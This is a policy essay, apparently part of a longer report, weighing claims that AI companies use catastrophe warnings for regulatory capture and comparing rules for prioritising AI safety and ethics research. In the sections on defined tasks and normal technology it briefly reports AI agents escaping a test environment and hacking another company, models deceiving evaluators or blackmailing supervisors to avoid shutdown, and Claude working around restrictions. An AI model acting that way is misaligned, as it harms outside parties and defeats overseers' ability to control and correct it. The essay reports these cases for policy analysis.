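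Gebru told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". A year earlier David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of the same thing. But they objected to nearly opposite policies. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted strict rules that would hurt start-ups, while Gebru thinks the companies want to regulate themselves.

California's SB 1047 counts against the idea that large companies want strict rules. This 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and pay for outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, and after they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

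A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to count companies as complying if they had made similar commitments to federal or European authorities. In May 2023 Altman had told senators that a government agency should license the most powerful models, but two years later he told them that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

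Trade groups have mostly lobbied for fewer rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

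Recent bills would also do little to keep out start-ups. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply only to a system that cost over $100 million to train and had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so small rivals would be exempt until they grew very large. The bill's weakness is that it excludes unreleased models and incidents during structured testing. It therefore probably would not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which came to light two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

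Gebru's version of the charge fits events better. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". But he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The companies got the light regulation Gebru says they wanted, but from a president who does not believe the warnings.

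People who believe the warnings have noticed that the companies ask for surprisingly little regulation. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, and recommended starting with laws like SB 53 and adding binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replied that it had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even SB 53, and that such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss him as another executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor". Amodei might answer that he was asking for what legislators would accept. Still, the large gap between the danger he describes and the remedy he proposes is some of the best evidence the critics have.

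### The antitrust suit

An agreement to slow down could serve the companies even without a new law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to hold back development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the suit focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

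A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. But if all the leading companies slow down together, they can keep their customers and spend less on training, while subscribers get worse products than competition would have given them. So a call for a joint slowdown does not prove that executives are putting safety ahead of profit. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, was suspicious for another reason, comparing the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

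But public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. Amodei had also raised the legal problem himself and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. The plaintiffs do not think the danger is invented. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself, and their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety.

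### Liability for harm already done

In the *Democracy Now!* interview, Gebru says executives lobby for self-regulation so that courts will not hold them "liable through existing laws". In their 2024 paper, she and Torres accuse the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to evade accountability. For example, presenting AI as an independent agent could make its maker seem less responsible for what it does.

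Companies have tried to shift responsibility to their AI systems without mentioning extinction. When a chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. California has since barred defendants from escaping liability by claiming that an AI system acted autonomously.

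The companies' conduct at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 gives Gebru's accusation some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, could not get direct answers about who is liable when a model causes a death or serious financial loss (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing*, 2026). Google's representative did say that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it, which is close to Gebru's own position.

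Musk is a better example, because he warns of catastrophe and owns a company that fought a rule against present harms. He said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and he supported SB 1047. But his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The Justice Department sued too. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Trump administration fought the original law while dismissing warnings of catastrophe, so opposing it did not require believing them.

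### What the federal bills would do to state laws

Most American rules on AI and discrimination or child safety come from the states. If Congress overrode those laws in exchange for a federal law on catastrophes, people really would lose protection from present harms to gain protection from future ones. Over the course of 2026, the proposals moved away from that exchange.

| Proposal | Rules for the most powerful models | Effect on state laws |
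|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Licensed auditors judge whether precautions against catastrophe are adequate | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Transparency reports, incident reports and a power to halt riskier models | Bars new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Overrides only weaker laws |
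| MONITOR Act, December | Government approval before release | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December | Binding standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Keeps stronger laws |

The June draft posed the greatest risk to protections against present harms. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, but *Transformer* warned that it could cancel some child-safety bills without an adequate federal replacement. In a letter opposing the draft, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would use it to challenge their laws in court. Some people who worry about catastrophe also disliked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

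The July bill was narrower. It kept state protections for minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules for businesses that use AI. A state could still punish an employer whose hiring software rejected black applicants. But the bill barred new audit requirements for developers, so it is less clear whether the state could make the software's developer pay for an independent bias audit. That would depend largely on how courts interpreted "developer".

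The SAFE AI Act is a counterexample to the claim that warnings help companies escape liability. Its sponsors drafted it in response to fears of losing control of AI, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For example, the owner of a website damaged by a rogue AI agent could seek compensation from the agent's maker. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills from late 2026, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the proposals in the table is law.

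### "Safety" as a label

The AI Now Institute says the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This is hard to deny given the origins of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders may have sincerely meant to be more responsible than a rival but still made the race faster.

The label "safety" means nothing if a company gives up its precautions when they become expensive. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working out how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned, saying that safety had taken second place to products. By contrast, Anthropic made its own work harder when it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after Claude misbehaved. The same company can do both, so we learn little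 from its use of the word "safety" until we know what it has given up.

Governments have also changed what "safety" covers. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government reported a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

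The change supports the critics' fear that a public body for AI safety will leave out discrimination. But fraud and child abuse are present harms, and nobody has shown that Anthropic asked ministers to narrow the remit. Gebru objects more generally to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security because, as Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her view, this can take decisions about AI out of public debate.

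### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, so the fear of superintelligence did not begin as advertising for its models. Some of the most prominent warnings still come from outside the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, and recently said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. Bengio is a university professor and runs a non-profit.

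Former employees have sometimes risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to give up his right to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. The company later let him keep them. He and Jacob Coxon both testified at the New York hearing, where Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that Coxon described a culture of moving fast and fixing things later.

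These people may have other interests. Campaigners need donations, and a frightening prediction attracts more attention than a mild one. But it is hard to see how Kokotajlo's testimony was meant to help OpenAI. Independence from AI companies does not show who is right, since the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein has no AI company to promote either and says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming.

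The policies people ask for are another clue to whose interests they serve. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had established safeguards. Companies whose value depends on ever more powerful models would lose heavily and could not control when the pause ended. Wang's warning in November, by contrast, was of a kind that requires almost no sacrifice from the speaker. Will Fithian noticed that it said neither that Meta would slow down nor that the government should make it do so.

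### Measures that both sides support

The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that talk of existential risk had reduced the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. The debate has since broadened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats and outside groups plan to investigate both AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance.

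Several proposals would address both kinds of harm. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter to operate, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company's board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and that no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That would reduce the concentrated power Gebru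 objects to, while government testing of high-risk systems would meet one of the safety researchers' main demands.

Such measures have some unexpected supporters. In *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world on board* (Kyler, 2026), the head of a coastal conservation group who opposes data centres for environmental reasons also favours bills against catastrophic risk. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, is glad that the companies want regulation but does not want to rely on their goodwill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he asks Congress to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

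People may still disagree about what an auditor should look for. An audit that checks only whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not show whether the model is biased against job applicants. Legislators could instead divide the work. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, wanted states to handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophes that cross state lines.

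### A speaker's motive and the truth of a warning

A company can profit from a warning that is true, just as a sound idea can have a disreputable origin. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent years disputing the evidence that these chemicals destroyed the ozone layer. In 1986, when it was well placed to sell the replacements, it supported international limits. Its commercial interest was obvious, but satellites and ground stations showed that the ozone was disappearing.

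Outsiders can check some warnings about AI too. Hugging Face is a separate company, so OpenAI could not easily have invented an attack on it. But when executives say an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, the public has to rely on people who may gain from being believed. The executives' motives would matter much less if auditors could test such models and publish their findings. Auditors might also find that a company had exaggerated the danger, which gives Gebru another reason to want them.

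## How research priorities could be set

Auditors and funders of AI research can't cover everything, so they need a way to decide what comes first. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build only systems with a defined task. The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the worse a danger would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Effective altruists ask how big a problem is, how much extra work would help, and how many people already work on it. Many researchers in AI ethics start with documented harm to people who have little power. These rules can lead to opposite priorities, partly because they rely on different facts about AI.

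### Systems with a defined task

A system is much easier to test if we know what it is for. Suppose a government uses software to select benefit claims for fraud investigation. An auditor can run the software on 30,000 old claims and compare its choices with what investigators later found. If it makes a serious error once in 10,000 claims on average, it has only about a 5% chance of making none in 30,000, because 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05. Finding no serious errors is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, provided the old claims resemble the new ones.

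Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can appropriately test AGI for safety because it is undefined. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast it with systems built for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard principles. Globaia lists four of the definitions they collected, and each describes a different machine. The broadest is "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", and no set of tests can represent every environment.

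*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, whose 16 authors include Margaret Mitchell, extends this criticism to the goals of the whole field. One of its six objections is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The paper also argues that the word "AGI" creates a false impression of agreement, encourages badly designed experiments, and makes political choices look technical. It adds that luck and money can lead a field to adopt a goal with little merit, and that people outside the field get no say. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals instead of one general one, and dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches.

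The obvious reply is to define AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The paper accepts that this might help, but argues that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it gives the field a single vision, which is hard to combine with many goals.

Progress in 2026 has weakened the scientific part of this case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. About a year later, Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, a general model. General models can now also complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. If funders had divided computing power evenly among narrow projects in 2025,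 these results might well have come later.

The argument about testing has held up better. A mathematician can check a proof Claude writes without testing Claude, but nobody can check in advance everything an agent will do on the internet. The swarm of agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company numbered 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down.

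A weaker version of Gebru and Torres's rule would limit how people use a general model without requiring the model to be narrow. A hospital could let the model summarise patients' notes but not prescribe drugs, and then test the summaries. This works only if the model stays within the limits, and in most of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude had worked around a restriction. A defined task doesn't guarantee safety either, since the Dutch benefits program had one and still discriminated by nationality.

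### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" for a basic rule of risk management. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while NASA engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

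For AI, Price suggests a comparison with airlines, which operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

The limit is generous, as Price seems to recognise. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while the same chance of a crash that kills 200 people amounts to 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. We also don't know what the AI equivalent of a flight is, since it could be a year or a new model. And nobody could show by testing that AI meets the standard, because by the same arithmetic as for the benefits program, that would take about 30 million trials without a disaster.

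Price's rule puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. He criticises *Nature*'s editors for calling warnings about extinction "fearmongering" when they lack the expertise to rule extinction out. Price answers the objection that his rule invites Pascal's mugging by saying that we have to rely on experts' judgement, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny.

His reply is reasonable, but the rule only identifies which dangers we may not ignore, not how much to spend on them. It also leaves out benefits, which are why people accept risks such as flying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes benefits into account by examining how much risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Price wants researchers to work on both present and future risks, and his rule doesn't make it less urgent to fix a biased welfare benefits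 program.

### What experts think the odds are

If Price's rule depends on expert judgement, the quality of that judgement matters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group published its latest results in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

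The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the median was 5% in 2023. TVW quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describing the new median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". This overstates the estimate, which also covers a permanent loss of power that people could survive.

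Four other sources give a sense of the spread:

- the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a regular panel of experts
- the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed discussed their reasons
- Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, on a survey by the news site Cybernews
- Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, on a survey by the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*

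| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2024 | 22 experts and forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% among the worried, 0.12% among sceptics |
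| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Catastrophe from AI this century | Over 40% of them gave at least 10% |
| *Svenska Dagbladet*, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or similar loss of control by 2050 | From very low to 60–80%; some declined to guess |

Even the sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times Price's limit, so on almost any of these figures, under his rule we should not ignore the danger. But the surveys are much weaker evidence of how large it is. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. The true share would be about 5% if no nonrespondents agreed with them, and about 95% if all did. Neither extreme is likely, but worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Who takes part can make a large difference to the result. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5%.

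AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the group worked hard to reduce this bias and that a rival survey had a response rate of only 4%. But AI Impacts' own rate in 2023 was 15%, so it has become harder to get answers. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

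Expertise in building AI may not help much with these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. Their low estimates of the risk may reflect that, though people who already fear catastrophe are also more likely to study those ideas. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a claim is scientific only if evidence could disprove it. Researchers can test the steps that would lead to human extinction without waiting to see whether it happens. For example, Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a deadly virus, because the order, temperature and timing of each step have to be right. Laboratories could measure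 how much AI helps with harmless versions of that work.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that both sides exaggerate how unusual AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because businesses and governments adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers make them, especially when mistakes are dangerous. They would therefore prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands.

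Forecasts that progress would be slow have done badly since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has long argued that AGI might come soon, so he is not a neutral judge, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow. Most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. Their mistake about speed is a reason to trust their 0.12% estimate less, but they could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

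Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that solving a mathematical problem is different from changing how a hospital works. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 became more sympathetic to their view, since a single product shouldn't change anyone's mind about the future of AI. By the same reasoning, one proof does not refute their view. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity is not evidence for or against it.

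The hacking incident is a bigger problem for them. It happened inside a company that builds AI, before any ordinary business had decided whether to trust the system. Slow adoption protects patients from an unreliable medical program, but not outsiders from accidents during development. Resilience would still help, since better security makes a company harder to hack, whether by a person or an AI.

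### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare causes by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. We can write the good that an extra dollar does as a product of the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Research priorities could be set by comparing problems on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase when a problem has little funding.

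Under this method, scale favours work on extinction, but neglectedness may not. An extra $10 million would add about 0.5% to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give this year, and 10% to the average of $100 million a year that Humanity AI's foundations have promised. Both totals are rough.

Some present harms also have a claim to priority because of their scale. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. The experts thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. Assuming people took cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality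 and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A loss of $100 billion is far smaller than extinction, so we can't use the study to compare the two.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that work on present harms and work on future catastrophe do not compete, because the scarcity is only apparent and safer machines would help with many of the problems critics consider more urgent. Some work does serve both aims, but a foundation with a limited budget must still choose what to fund.

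### Those with the least power first

A different rule gives priority to people whom AI is already harming and who can do least about it. One argument for this rule is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Another argument is that a government that has wrongly accused a family of fraud owes that family something it does not owe to people who might suffer from an accident in 2035.

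Poor people would also die in a global catastrophe, and they would probably have the least protection from a smaller one. A supporter of the rule can agree and still think that repairing an injustice comes before reducing a risk. The word "documented" is a bigger problem, because researchers tend to document harm where there are good records, journalists and courts, so the people with the least power may not appear in the evidence. Someone who takes the rule seriously would spend part of the money looking for unrecorded harm.

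### Dividing $10 million

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide between auditing a welfare algorithm and research on loss of control. The algorithm runs in five regions and wrongly accuses families of fraud. An audit costs $2 million per region, and the foundation would start where the errors are worst. All the figures below are assumptions:

- The first audit saves 4,000 families from a false accusation, and each later one saves half as many as the one before.
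- A false accusation does as much harm as losing one year of healthy life.
- The chance of a fatal loss of control this century is 10%. It would kill all 8 billion people alive today, who would otherwise have an average of 40 healthy years left. People not yet born don't count.
- Spending $1 billion on research would remove 1% of that risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and smaller sums would have a proportionate effect.

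With these figures, $2 million of research removes 0.002% of the risk, which saves 0.1 × 0.00002 × 8 billion = 16,000 lives in expectation, or 640,000 healthy years. The best audit saves 4,000. A foundation that wanted the most good per dollar would spend everything on research.

The table shows what happens if we replace the 10% with the sceptics' 0.12%, or assume that research is a thousand times less effective.

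| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Healthy years saved per $2 million of research | Best division of the $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 640,000 | All to research |
| 0.12% | 1% | 7,680 | All to research |
| 10% | 0.001% | 640 | $6 million to audits, $4 million to research |
| 0.12% | 0.001% | 8 | All to audits |

The two sides argue mostly about the chance of catastrophe, but here even using the sceptics' figure does not change the answer on its own. The answer depends on how much the research would achieve, which none of the surveys in the earlier table measures. Estimates of that could be wrong by a far larger factor than estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

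Even someone who doubts that research works could have reason to fund it over audits. If they think there is only a 1% chance that the first row is right, and that otherwise research achieves nothing, they would still expect 6,400 healthy years per $2 million, more than from the best audit. To favour the audits, they would have to be almost certain that research is useless, or think that it might do harm. It could do harm, because methods for making models follow instructions have also made them more profitable, which encouraged companies to build them faster. If research is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero and all the money should go to audits.

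The other rules divide the money differently. Gebru and Torres's rule favours the audits, since the algorithm has a defined task and an auditor can test it. They would be very unlikely to fund research meant to make AGI acceptable, but they might support tests that could show a company's model was unfit for release. Price's rule would require the foundation to take the catastrophe seriously in all four rows, even the last, where the known research is nearly useless. In that row, he might want the foundation to fund a search for better ideas.

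The justice rule requires paying for all five audits first. How far this departs from a ranking by expected benefits depends on the row. In the second row, a supporter of the priority view would choose the first audit if a year of a wrongly accused family's life counted about twice as much as an average year, which many people would accept. In the first row, it would have to count 160 times as much. A supporter who believes that the government owes these families a remedy would not make this calculation.

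Since so much depends on whether research works, the foundation could spend its first $1 million paying an independent group to test particular safety methods. The group could test whether the methods reduce unintended actions by current models, and whether they keep working as the models improve. The results would be better than a guess, though they would not tell us how to control a superintelligence.

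### Work that serves both aims

Some projects are worth funding under several of these rules. Audits are the clearest example. Much of their cost comes from getting access to a company's systems and staff, and an auditor who has access can look for more than one kind of harm if the law allows it. According to Transformer, audits under a recent Illinois law assess whether a company follows its own safety plan, which may not mention discrimination.

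Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help both groups too. Roytburg and Miller suggest using it to audit algorithms for bias. An auditor might discover, for example, that a benefits program infers nationality from other details on the form. In return, safety researchers could borrow participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, to decide which human values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller also propose shared tests that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. They would like conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together and to use reviewers from both fields.

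Aviation became safe partly because investigators study accidents and near misses and share what they learn. AI developers could report incidents as different as a wrongful benefits decision and an agent's break-in to a website to the same body, which might notice a common cause. Even a simple deadline for reports would help, given the two-month delay over Claude's false tip to the police.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent many kinds of harm without waiting for researchers to agree on which is worst. It works best for harm that a company could afford to pay for, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company and no one could sue after extinction. Courts can still make companies more careful about small failures, and that care may prevent some large ones.

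These overlaps don't remove every choice. A family appealing against a fraud accusation needs an explanation it can show to a judge, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding what it plans to do, and the same tool may not provide both. An investigator with a hundred incident reports has to choose which to examine first. Some work also addresses only one problem, such as compensating a family that lost its home or researching how to contain future agents.
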